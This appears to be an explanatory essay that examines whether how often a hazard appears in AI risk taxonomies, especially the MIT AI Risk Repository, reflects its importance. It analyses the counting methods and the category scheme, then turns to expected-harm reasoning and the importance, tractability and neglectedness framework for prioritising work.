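# Whether a hazard's frequency across AI risk taxonomies tracks its importance

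## AI risk taxonomies and the claim that some hazards are neglected

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the ways artificial intelligence could cause harm into named categories. Universities, companies and governments have published dozens of them, nearly all since 2020, often under the name "framework". Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collect these documents and count how many mention each hazard. Some hazards, such as leaks of personal data, appear in most taxonomies, while others appear in only a handful. People who read the counts often conclude that the field is neglecting the hazards with few mentions. Whether the counts support that conclusion depends on what taxonomies list and how hazards get onto the lists.

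A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a chatbot that leaks medical records or a model that helps someone build a weapon. Risk, in the usual technical sense, also takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A loose stair is a hazard, and the risk depends on how many people climb it and how far they would fall. Writers on AI seldom distinguish the two terms. Of the 65 taxonomies that the MIT team had collected by April 2025, only eight defined "risk" explicitly, and six of those combined probability with severity. The team itself used a looser definition that covers any possible unfortunate occurrence connected with AI. A taxonomy can therefore include an item without anyone having estimated its likelihood or severity, so "hazard" is the more accurate word for most of what these lists contain.

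A typical taxonomy has two levels. In 2022, Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, published one for language models. It has six broad areas, from discrimination to environmental and socioeconomic harms, each with several entries. The four entries under "malicious uses" are cheaper disinformation, help with writing code for cyberattacks, fraud, and illegitimate surveillance and censorship.

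### Who uses taxonomies, and what an omission can cost

Developers can use a taxonomy as a checklist before they release a system. In an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024), Peter Slattery, who leads the MIT project, gave the example of a company that sees security vulnerabilities on the list and arranges penetration testing, in which friendly attackers try to break into the system before real attackers do. Taxonomies also shape automated tests. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which was built for auditors, cites AIR 2024, a list of 314 risk types drawn from eight government regulations and sixteen corporate policies. The AIR-Bench benchmark tests AI models against that list. If none of the twenty-four source documents mentions a hazard, the method doesn't prompt anyone to write a test for it.

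Auditors have to decide which harms to look for, and a published list is an obvious place to start. But they also need ways to measure those harms, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* describes the MIT collection as a map that does not show how to measure any one risk. Risk assessors, who try to put probabilities on harms, also use taxonomies. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) treats a full enumeration of AI harms as intractable. Its method uses a taxonomy for broad coverage at the upper levels and leaves the lower levels for the assessor to fill in. The upper categories therefore largely guide the assessor's search, and if none covers a hazard, the assessor has little to prompt a search for it.

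Regulators also need lists, because a company cannot tell how to comply with a law or code of practice that refers only to "harm" in general. In the United States, 31 states have set up committees to study AI, and 18 of those had published reports when Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues examined them in *Regulating AI* (2026). The hazards a committee names are the ones its legislature is likely to hear recommendations about.

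*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on young people's safety with AI, identified 34 types of risk in the research and looked for each in YAIR, an existing taxonomy of youth AI risks. YAIR fully covered 12, partly covered 16 and had no counterpart for 6. The reviewers also compared the countermeasures that researchers had proposed with an MIT taxonomy and found six groups that did not fit, including consent shared between child and family and designs that help a child disengage from an AI companion. They explain that the MIT taxonomy covers what an organization can do to a model, its data and its governance, whereas these measures concern relationships and child development. An auditor could therefore apply such a taxonomy in full to a children's product without checking whether it helps a lonely child log off.

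### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Most counts of how often taxonomies mention a hazard come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of hazards extracted from other people's taxonomies. Its team sorts the hazards by cause (whether a human or an AI system is responsible, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment) and by subject. There are seven subject domains, such as misinformation, divided into 24 subdomains, such as "false or misleading information". According to MIT's computer science laboratory, the team built on two earlier taxonomies and based the subject scheme on Weidinger's. The team started with her six areas and added or reworded categories whenever a batch of extracted hazards did not fit.

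MIT counts more than 370,000 users of the project's website and over 360 citations of the repository, including in the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* offers the database to researchers, developers, businesses, evaluators, auditors, policymakers and regulators as a common frame of reference.

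The team found its documents in three ways, beginning with a database search on 4 April 2024. It searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers for texts that combined a term for AI with a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and with "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The searches and the later steps together produced 17,288 distinct records. Two researchers screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, software that learns from each decision to keep or reject a record and ranks the unread ones by likely relevance. They stopped once they had met several conditions, including 50 irrelevant records in a row, which left 9,343 records unread. The researchers had picked four key papers in advance to check the ranking, and the software ranked one of them several thousand places down. They switched to a different model, which placed that paper within the first two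 records.

Next the team searched the reference lists of the accepted documents and later works that cited them. It also asked the documents' authors and other experts what was missing from its provisional list. Of the 43 documents in the first version, 21 came from the database search, 13 from citations and 9 from experts' suggestions. So slightly more than half came through connections within the field, which matters for how independent the documents are of one another.

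The exclusion rules matter at least as much as the search. The team wanted broad taxonomies, so it excluded documents about a single category of risk, a single industry or a single country, as well as documents not in English. Even a long, careful classification would be excluded if it covered only the ways people might mistreat AI systems. A hazard can therefore have an active specialist literature and still appear rarely in the repository.

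One researcher then copied every category and subcategory of risk from each accepted document, keeping the original wording and recording page numbers. Each copied item is an entry. Another researcher assigned each entry to a subdomain, choosing the most relevant one if several fit. For example, the entry "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information", from Weidinger's taxonomy, belongs in the repository's subdomain on compromised privacy. In the April 2025 version, the team could place 87% of entries; the rest lacked detail or did not describe a risk.

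The MIT AI Risk Repository has grown quickly since its first release. Its *Repository Update* (2025) gives the history of the four versions, and *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), published in *Patterns* in March, gives the latest totals.

| Version | Date | Taxonomies | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 777 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | about 1,070 |
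| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 |
| 4 | December 2025 (journal article March 2026) | 74 | 1,725 |

The first 43 taxonomies supplied about 18 entries each, while the nine added in April 2025 supplied roughly 60 each, so a few very detailed documents can shift the balance of entries in the database. Experts and readers recommended 44 documents between May 2024 and March 2025, and the team accepted 22, but it did not run a new systematic search for the additions up to April 2025. The team also added a subdomain to the original 23 to cover multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact.

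### From "rarely mentioned" to "neglected"

When the repository appeared in August 2024, Slattery told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that he was surprised taxonomies "so infrequently mentioned" three hazards. These were AI welfare and rights (how people ought to treat AI systems if those systems can suffer or have interests), the loss of consensus reality (personalized AI-generated misinformation leaving people without a shared picture of the facts), and competitive dynamics (pressure on companies or states in an AI race to release systems before they are safe). Each appeared in at most 12% of the taxonomies. The article that included the interview called AI welfare "relatively underexplored", and in April 2025 the team applied the same description to AI welfare and multi-agent risks.

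Read literally, that phrase only compares one hazard with others within a set of documents, and anyone with the spreadsheet can check the comparison. The team also warned that the database does not record how likely or harmful any hazard is, that including a hazard does not endorse its significance, and that the catalog does not rank risks by importance.

To call a hazard neglected is to say that it receives less work than it warrants, and a tally of mentions doesn't measure how much work a hazard warrants. In ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, Neil Thompson, the MIT economist who directs the research group behind the repository, worried about everyone focusing on one risk while "overlooking others of similar importance". Such an imbalance is a mistake if the overlooked hazard is as important as the popular one, but it may be sensible if the overlooked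 hazard is much less important. The repository can show the imbalance, but it doesn't record how important each hazard is.

It is easy to go from saying that few taxonomies mention a hazard to saying that the hazard is neglected, and the MIT team did so in its April 2025 discussion of future research. It judged that several areas seemed underexplored relative to their importance, and suggested that AI welfare might deserve more attention, but it offered no measure of importance. The judgment could still be right, and the researchers may have had other good reasons for it, but the counts don't establish it.

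Later users reasoned the same way. An appendix to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, recommended the repository for finding "underrepresented risks, such as AI welfare and rights". The word "underrepresented" implies that a hazard falls short of its proper share, but the appendix doesn't give that share. The same sentence described competitive dynamics as an emerging area, so a low count was read as a gap in one case and as a sign of novelty in the other. Both readings are possible, and the count alone isn't enough to decide between them.

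Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argued in *Brainrot* that deskilling (the loss of mental skills through reliance on AI) and addiction to AI systems are "overlooked" risks, a claim they also made in the paper's title. They used the MIT scheme to map the field, but their counts came from the technical reports of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, and from titles and abstracts at leading AI conferences. Among some 18,000 conference papers in 2025, their keyword search found 10 on threats to users' cognition or mental health. Across the proceedings they examined, they found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

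Chalkidis and Søgaard make a better case than most because they do not rely on counts alone. They also reviewed studies that link heavy reliance on AI with cognitive decline and dependence, and they suggested why companies and researchers might overlook such harms: no regulation requires attention to them, they are hard to detect in a single AI response, and a remedy that encourages people to use a product less has no obvious commercial appeal. The counts are weaker evidence, because keyword searches of machine-learning conferences will miss work in psychology or education. Chalkidis and Søgaard noted that both threats receive considerable attention in academia and the media. They therefore showed only that one technical community and its industry rarely discuss these harms.

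Migineishvili and colleagues also make the reverse inference, from frequent listing to importance. They compared the hazards in 18 state committee reports with those in the repository papers they classed as related to human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology. The two distributions differed by more than chance would readily explain (a chi-squared test gave p = 0.015). The largest gap was for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, which 48% of the papers and none of the reports mentioned. Cyberattacks and weapons showed a similar pattern. Migineishvili and colleagues concluded that the reports "significantly underemphasized" such scenarios and "disproportionately highlighted" opaque AI systems, which half of the reports mentioned, compared with a third of the papers.

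Both verdicts rely on the assumption that the research papers have the right emphasis, which the statistical test cannot establish. The test detects a difference between two groups of writers, and would have given the same result if the state committees had the better emphasis. Migineishvili and colleagues called the frequencies "only a rough proxy of attention" and acknowledged that neither policymakers nor researchers hold an ideal perspective. Yet the verdicts require evidence of more than attention. Half the literature might mention a hazard because it threatens a great many people, or because it was prominent in an early taxonomy that later writers adapted. The two inferences to test are therefore that a rarely listed hazard is neglected and that a frequently listed one is important.

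## What a coverage count measures

People use two numbers to measure how well taxonomies cover a hazard. The document share is the percentage of taxonomies that mention the hazard at least once. The entry share is the percentage of all extracted entries that fall under it. Suppose ten taxonomies contain 100 entries in total. Eight of them have one entry each on privacy, and one has twelve entries on deepfakes, while the other nine have none. Privacy then has a document share of 80% and an entry share of 8%. Deepfakes have a document share of 10% and an entry share of 12%, so they rank far below privacy by document share but above it by entry share.

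The MIT repository contains reversals of this kind. In its April 2025 version, toxic content (hate speech, pornography and the like) made up 8% of the entries and unfair discrimination 6%, but 63% of the documents mentioned discrimination and only 33% mentioned toxic content. Documents that covered toxic content had five or six entries on it on average, while those that covered discrimination had a little over two. Slattery and colleagues' definition of toxic content ranges from extremism and child sexual abuse material to profanity, and a taxonomy can easily list each of these separately. Headings also count as entries, so a document's "privacy risks" heading and the leaks listed under it are separate entries.

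Multi-agent risks and competitive dynamics differ even more sharply. In April 2025, multi-agent risks had about 46 entries, all from three documents, while competitive dynamics had about 19 entries from thirteen documents. These entry counts are estimates, worked back from the percentages in Slattery and colleagues' breakdown of entries by cause. Multi-agent risks therefore got more than twice as much coverage as competitive dynamics when measured by entries, but less than a quarter as much when measured by documents.

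Comparing a share of documents with a share of risk entries can make a contrast look larger than it is. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy called AI welfare underexplored and said it made up less than 1% of risks, just after reporting that 76% of documents covered "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The smaller figure is the share of entries in one subdomain, while the 76% is the share of documents covering the whole domain that contains it. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, put AI welfare at 2% of documents. That is still very low, but the like-for-like comparison is with other subdomains' document shares.

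The document share is the better of the two measures for judging how widely writers recognize a hazard, because it gives a taxonomy with 200 entries no more weight than one with ten. Most claims about rarely mentioned hazards also rely on it.

### The counts for all 24 subdomains

For each document in the repository, Slattery and colleagues publish marks showing the subdomains in which it has at least one entry. Adding up the marks gives the document shares below. Two of the 74 documents contained no risks the team could classify, so the latest shares are percentages of 72. The columns for earlier versions use the same marks but count only the documents in the database at the time, of which the team could classify 63 and 41. The first digit of each subdomain's number gives its domain.

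| Subdomain | Documents, March 2026 | Share, March 2026 | Share, April 2025 | Share, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 45 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 43 | 60% | 57% | 54% |
| 2.1 Compromised privacy | 41 | 57% | 59% | 61% |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 39 | 54% | 56% | 59% |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 36 | 50% | 51% | 41% |
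| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 35 | 49% | 48% | 46% |
| 6.2 Increased inequality and worse employment | 31 | 43% | 41% | 34% |
| 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 29 | 40% | 41% | 37% |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | 27 | 38% | 37% | 39% |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 27 | 38% | 40% | 34% |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | 27 | 38% | 38% | 32% |
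| 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 25 | 35% | 37% | 32% |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | 25 | 35% | 33% | 27% |
| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | 24 | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 24 | 33% | 32% | 24% |
| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 23 | 32% | 35% | 32% |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | 22 | 31% | 33% | 29% |
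| 6.5 Governance failure | 20 | 28% | 30% | 34% |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 19 | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | 14 | 19% | 21% | 12% |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | 12 | 17% | 17% | 20% |
| 3.2 Polluted information ecosystem, loss of consensus reality | 12 | 17% | 16% | 12% |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 5 | 7% | 5% | no category yet |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | 2 | 3% | 3% | 2% |

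No taxonomy covers all 24 subdomains. The median taxonomy covers 8 and the broadest covers 20, and the average subdomain appears in about 35% of taxonomies. That average is a fairer baseline than 100% for judging whether a hazard is rarely mentioned. Nineteen of the 24 subdomains each appear in fewer than half of the taxonomies, including AI systems that pursue their own goals, a hazard few people would call obscure.

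In the journal article, cyberattacks and weapons are subdomain 4.2 and fraud is 4.3, but the project's website swaps the two numbers. Matching subdomains by number across the two sources would therefore mix them up.

### How the size of a category affects its share

Broad categories get more mentions than narrow ones. The socioeconomic and environmental domain appears in 76% of the documents, but its six subdomains appear in between 19% and 43% each. A writer could therefore use the same data to argue that the field takes economic and social harm seriously, citing the 76%, or that it overlooks competitive dynamics, citing the 19%.

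If two categories are merged, the share of documents that mention the new category equals the sum of the two old shares minus the share that mention both. The new share is therefore never smaller than the larger of the old ones. If a category is split, neither part can have a higher share than the whole, and usually both have lower ones. A finer set of categories therefore tends to make hazards look rarer, even though the documents haven't changed.

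Competitive dynamics and governance failure show how much this can matter. When the MIT team first reviewed the entries that did not fit its starting taxonomy, it described one recurring theme as competitive dynamics "or other failures of governance". It then split that theme into two subdomains, which appear in 19% and 28% of the documents. Eight documents mention both, so a single subdomain would have appeared in 26 documents, or 36%, and would have ranked above toxic content and overreliance. The hazard whose rarity surprised Slattery in 2024 would have looked about average in frequency.

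The team also split one subdomain in two after classifying all 777 entries in the first version, separating AI systems' harmful goals from their dangerous capabilities (such as skill at deception or hacking). Harmful goals now appear in 49% of documents and dangerous capabilities in 26%, while the combined subdomain would appear in 51%. The capabilities look only half as widely recognized as the goals, but 17 of the 19 documents that mention the capabilities also mention the goals, so the split mostly shows which documents go into more detail.

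All twelve documents that mention unequal performance, where a system works worse for some groups than for others, also mention unfair discrimination. If the team had counted unequal performance as a form of unfair discrimination, the table would have lost a hazard with a 17% share, and the share for unfair discrimination, the most common hazard, would have stayed the same.

A broad category can also hide a hazard that few taxonomies mention. The subdomain on cyberattacks and weapons includes malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A taxonomy that mentions only AI-written malware counts the same as one that discusses engineered pandemics. Although the subdomain's share is 60%, the share of taxonomies that mention biological weapons could be much lower, and the subdomain table would not show that gap.

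Other reviews use different scopes and categories. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) narrowed 1,781 documents to 86 papers, sorted the risks it found into 13 categories, and listed 50 contributing sources of risk separately. Following the European Union's AI Act, it counted only threats that can affect whole societies or economies. Its list includes structural discrimination and loss of control, but a leak that harms one patient would not meet the definition. A count over those 86 papers would therefore give some hazards a different share, because both the papers and the categories differ.

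### Where the categories came from

The MIT team built its subdomains through best-fit framework synthesis, revising Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy until nearly every entry had a place. Starting from an existing taxonomy is faster than building a new one, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen framework creates "a particular 'lens'" on all the other material.

Weidinger's taxonomy is one of the 74 documents in the count, as are two related taxonomies she led, from 2021 and 2023. The team chose Weidinger's taxonomy as the starting point for its scheme because researchers had cited it heavily, she and her colleagues had revised it over several publications, and its categories appeared common among other taxonomies. The last reason makes the count partly circular, because the team chose the first categories in part for looking common and then found that they were.

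The marks give an idea of the size of the effect. Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy has entries in 13 of the present subdomains, which have an average document share of 42%, compared with 28% for the other eleven. Removing her three taxonomies from the count narrows the gap only from 14 percentage points to 11. Most of the remaining gap may be real, because a well-read group would list the hazards that most other writers also list. But the starting scheme also set the width of each category, and the team fitted later categories around it from whatever was left over.

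Slattery and colleagues tested their scheme on 100 entries, revised it, tested it on another 100, and revised it again before classifying the remaining 577. Infringements of AI welfare and rights were among the themes that still lacked a place at the second revision, and the team described them in its notes as a "minor theme". The team gave them their own subdomain within AI system safety, reasoning that safety could include the safety of AI systems from humans. The subdomain's low share is accurate, since hardly any of these taxonomies discuss the subject, but a category created for a theme already known to be minor was bound to start with a low count.

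Autonomous weapons had their own subdomain in the second draft of the scheme but had lost it by the third, and the final version groups them with cyberattacks and other weapons. The table therefore doesn't show what share of documents covers them, and a hazard without its own row can't appear neglected.

The rule of one subdomain per entry also affects the shares. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could count as misinformation or as malicious use. If a coder files such an entry under malicious use, the document gets no mark for misinformation unless the coder files another of its entries there. Hazards that writers usually discuss as part of something else will therefore lose marks. Loss of consensus reality is a likely case, because writers often present it as a result of deliberate disinformation, which has its own subdomain with a 50% share. The outcome also depends on the coder's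 judgment, although coders discussed some entries with the team.

Multi-agent risks raise a separate problem because the subdomain was added in April 2025, after the team had classified 56 documents. All five marks for it belong to documents that joined the repository in April 2025 or later, and Slattery and colleagues do not report rechecking the older documents for the hazard. Perhaps none of the 56 mentioned it, but it seems at least as likely that some did and that the coders, lacking a multi-agent category, filed those entries under security, robustness or conflicting goals.

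Of the 18 documents added since the subdomain became available, five (28%) mention multi-agent risks, which would put the hazard level with governance failure. The sample is tiny, and the newer documents may reflect a real rise in interest as companies began to deploy more AI agents. Even so, the published 7% almost certainly understates how often current taxonomies mention the hazard. Multi-agent risks were one of two examples that Slattery and colleagues gave in 2026 of hazards that appear in relatively few frameworks.

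### How the choice of documents affects the counts

Competitive dynamics appeared in 12% of the team's documents in August 2024 and 21% in April 2025. In between, the team had added 22 documents, eight of which mentioned the hazard. It then added nine more, only one of which mentioned it, and the share fell to 19%. These shifts reflect which documents the team added rather than changes in the hazard's importance.

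The changes also don't reliably track writers' attention over time, because many of the added documents were not new. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), the 13 documents added that December included government, industry and academic work from as early as 2018. Two of the five that mentioned competitive dynamics, by Clarke (2022) and Maas (2023), appeared before the team ran its original search in April 2024. If that search had found them, the first published share would have been 16% instead of 12%.

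With so few documents, chance alone would produce some of this movement. The first count found the hazard in five of 41 documents. If those documents were a random sample from a much larger population of taxonomies, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 5% to 26%, which includes the later figures of 21% and 19%. The real uncertainty is probably wider, since the documents are not a random sample and some of them share authors or borrow from one another.

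The overall ordering is more stable than any single share. Across the 23 subdomains that existed from the start, the rank correlation between the first 41 documents and the 31 added after August 2024 is 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical ordering and 0 no relation. Discrimination and weapons rank near the top in both groups, and AI welfare ranks last in both. The counts therefore reflect a consistent pattern in what taxonomies list, but positions in the middle of the table are much less stable. Overreliance appears in 24% of the first group and 45% of the second, and governance failure falls from 34% to 19%.

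AI welfare illustrates the effect of the rule against single-subject documents. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Long, Sebo and colleagues, is in the bibliography of the repository's journal article but is not one of the 74 documents counted. Under the rule, even a hundred such reports would not change the hazard's document share.

However, the team has not applied the rule evenly. The count includes *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, though its only mark is for the hazard in its title. Including it makes little difference to the document share, which would be 6% without it. It could change the entry share more, because a document devoted to one hazard can supply dozens of entries on it. The set has no equivalent document on AI welfare, so the choice of what to include may explain part of the gap between the two hazards' entry shares.

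### What a single mention records

A mark in the table means that at least one entry in a document fits the subdomain, whether the document covers the hazard in a chapter or a line. Hendrycks and colleagues' 2023 overview of catastrophic risks has marks in six subdomains, while a 2024 catalog by Gipiškis and colleagues has marks in 20. Where the two overlap, each adds one to the count, even though a short list usually reflects a stronger judgment about what belongs on it. An entry that mentions a hazard to play it down also counts if it describes the risk clearly enough to classify.

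Some taxonomies include information about likelihood, which the count leaves out. Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy labels half of its 20 risks "observed", meaning that there was already evidence of them, and the other half "anticipated". Hate speech and leaks of private data were observed, while help with cyberattacks, fraud and mass surveillance was anticipated. All of these get the same mark in the subdomain table. The 2022 labels are out of date, and an anticipated harm can turn out to be worse than an observed one, but readers of the original can at least see the distinction.

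While Slattery and colleagues were developing the MIT scheme, an outside expert suggested recording severity and probability, since policymakers would want them. They left that for future work. Severity ratings that experts supplied separately are a better source for such judgments than the number of documents marked as covering a hazard.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a stricter threshold for laws and other governance documents, counting how many give each subdomain "good coverage" rather than a passing mention. Some results differ from the taxonomy counts. Transparency is among the better-covered subjects, though only 31% of taxonomies mention it, and power centralization is among the less well covered, though 40% of taxonomies do. AI welfare and multi-agent risks have weak coverage in both. The Initiative suggests that the pattern may reflect how mature a topic is in policy debate, whether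 technical or legal frameworks exist to deal with it, and how directly it corresponds to concepts regulators already use. Regulators have dealt with privacy for decades, which would help explain its good coverage whether or not it is the most harmful item on the list.

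## What makes a hazard important and what makes it neglected

A person who calls a hazard important may mean that the harm would be terrible or that it is likely. "Risk" has the same ambiguity. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists five technical meanings of the word, including an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability and its statistical expectation value. Lung cancer, smoking and a smoker's odds of getting lung cancer can therefore all be called risks, and two people can agree on every fact about a hazard and still disagree about how big a risk it is.

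### Severity, probability and expected harm

Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens, and probability is how likely it is to happen. A large asteroid impact would be extremely severe but is very unlikely in any given year. A chatbot will almost certainly make a spelling mistake today, and hardly anyone will be worse off. To compare such hazards, an analyst multiplies each possible size of harm by its probability and adds up the results:

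Expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Here h₁ to hₙ are the possible amounts of harm, including zero, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities, which add up to 1.

Suppose a company's chatbot has a 90% chance of leaking nothing this year, a 9% chance of leaking 1,000 medical records and a 1% chance of leaking a million. The expected harm is 0 + 90 + 10,000 = 10,090 leaked records. The million-record leak accounts for 99% of that total, even though the most likely outcome is no leak.

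*Three conceptions of risk* describes probability times severity as the standard account of risk and defends it against two newer ones. One replaces probability with how little would have to change for the event to occur, and the other replaces it with how abnormal the event would be. The paper argues that neither is acceptable in a theory of how people should make decisions.

The harms can be added up only if they share a unit. The number of deaths is a common choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but many AI hazards kill nobody. Health economists partly solve this problem with the disability-adjusted life year, which adds years of life lost to early death and years spent ill, with the years of illness weighted by severity. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) gives weights of 0.006 for chickenpox and 0.113 for severe malaria, where 0 is full health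 and 1 is death.

Comparing health with money requires another exchange rate. Most of the studies Oehlsen cites value an extra healthy year at between half a year's and ten years' income. The choice of rate could therefore make a hazard that kills people seem up to 20 times worse relative to one that impoverishes them. A leaked medical record and the loss of a shared understanding of the facts would each need their own weight before anyone could compare them with these harms.

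The comparison is simpler with two invented hazards that cause only deaths. Hazard A is certain to kill 10 people every year. Hazard B has a 1% chance each year of killing 100,000 people and otherwise kills nobody. A is more probable, but B is so much more severe that its expected harm is 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 deaths a year, a hundred times A's.

### Extreme outcomes, irreversible harm and who suffers

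A risk manager who accepts this arithmetic may still give B more weight than its 1,000 expected deaths. Harm can grow faster than the number of direct victims. For example, a disaster that kills 100,000 people at once could overwhelm hospitals and cause many further deaths. The manager can count those further deaths as part of the severity without changing the formula.

Risk aversion is different, because it is a preference about the gamble itself. A risk-averse manager would accept a somewhat higher expected number of deaths to rule out the disaster. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it. It acknowledges that risk aversion can make the two unequal in value but considers the approximation good. That is probably true for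 moderate harms, but for a harm on B's scale, the approximation leaves out the extra weight a risk-averse manager would give to avoiding the disaster.

Extreme outcomes also deserve close attention for a statistical reason. In a talk that used gold to represent whatever people value, the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016) pointed out that measuring five people gives a fair idea of average height, but sampling five random places gives a poor idea of how much gold the world contains. Quite likely none of the five will have any, and if one happens to be rich in gold, the estimate will be far too high. Hazards like B pose the same problem, because over ten years B has a 90% chance of killing nobody, while A kills 100 people. Anyone who estimated expected harm from the deaths in a decade when B killed nobody would rank A above B.

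Whether a harm can be reversed matters separately from its size. A city can rebuild after a flood that kills thousands and build higher walls before the next one, but no one can recover or learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors. 80,000 Hours cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that the main measure of an action's effect on long-run welfare is whether it raises or lowers the risk of civilization ending. In the 80,000 Hours scoring table, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1% is worth about as much as curing cancer. Someone who gives less weight to people not yet born would set a very different exchange rate between the two, and 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain.

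Expected harm also leaves out who suffers. Ten deaths a year among well-paid volunteers count the same in expected harm as ten among bystanders who never agreed to the activity and gain nothing from it. Hansson (2013), in *Risk*, treats consent and the fair distribution of risks as ethical questions that risk managers should address explicitly. Expected harm is still the most useful starting point for judging importance, because it makes unlike hazards comparable. But where irreversibility or unfairness would change how two hazards rank, an analyst should say so separately instead of including that judgment in a single number.

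### The importance, tractability and neglectedness framework

Even a correct ranking by expected harm is not enough to show where extra work would do the most good, because that also depends on tractability, meaning how much a given amount of extra work would reduce the expected harm. The best-known way of combining the two is the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others. According to *ITN framework*, an entry on the movement's EA Forum, Holden Karnofsky first developed the framework around 2013 for a project that became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Cotton-Barratt produced a quantitative version in late 2014, which 80,000 Hours adopted.

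The quantitative version splits the good that an extra dollar does into three ratios. Wiebe (2019), in *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, writes them out, and their product is:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The intermediate quantities cancel, so the equation is true by definition. It breaks one hard question into parts that people can estimate separately. 80,000 Hours calls the parts scale, solvability and neglectedness.

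Scale is the benefit of solving a given share of the problem. Solvability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. 80,000 Hours estimates it by imagining that direct effort doubles. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in effort that an extra dollar provides, so it depends only on how much work is already under way. An extra $1 million doubles the effort in a $1 million field but adds 1% in a $100 million field. Cotton-Barratt prefers the term "uncrowdedness", because some people use "neglectedness" to mean that an area should get more resources.

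Uncrowdedness is a separate factor because work on a problem has diminishing returns. People tend to do the easiest and most useful work first, so later work achieves less. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) gives the simplest case, in which progress X depends on the logarithm of work W, so that X = a log W. Every doubling of work then adds the same amount of progress, and one more unit of work adds roughly a/W. Going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, so a dollar achieves a hundred times as much in the smaller field if the two problems are otherwise alike.

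### How the smaller hazard can come first

Suppose a government already spends $1 million a year on hazard A and $100 million on hazard B, and has another $1 million to allocate. The extra money would halve A's harm but cut B's by only 0.1%.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 1,000 |
| Lives saved for each 1% of the problem solved | 0.1 | 10 |
| Percentage of the problem solved for each 1% more resources | 0.5 | 0.1 |
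| Percentage increase in resources from an extra $1 million | 100 | 1 |
| Lives saved a year by the extra $1 million | 5 | 1 |

The bottom row is the product of the three rows above it. B has a hundred times A's expected harm, but the money saves five times as many lives if it goes to A, so A has the higher priority.

The 0.1% cut is relative, so it lowers B's yearly probability from 1% to 0.999%. A cut of 0.1 percentage points, from 1% to 0.9%, would save an expected 100 lives a year and make B a much higher priority. With harms this large, a small disagreement about what a program achieves can reverse the priorities, and few people can estimate such small changes in probability with any confidence. A manager who gives a death in a mass disaster more than five times the weight of an isolated death would also choose B.

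The ranking also depends on the size of the budget. Suppose each further $1 million halves A's remaining harm again, or cuts B's remaining harm by 0.1%. The first three payments to A save 5, 2.5 and 1.25 lives a year. A fourth would save only about 0.6, less than the same money would save if spent on B. The next 470 or so payments should therefore go to B before A is the better choice again. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes the priority of the next unit of spending on a problem from the priority of the problem as a whole. A comes first for someone with $1 million to give, but B should get nearly all of a budget of several hundred million dollars.

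### Objections to the framework

There may be good reasons why few people work on a problem. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which contributes to almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Only a tiny number of institutes work on preventing its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. Neglect is more likely to be justified when funders are well informed and share the same goals. They would move money toward whatever achieved the most per dollar until every funded problem offered the same return, and the problems left with no money would be the ones least worth funding.

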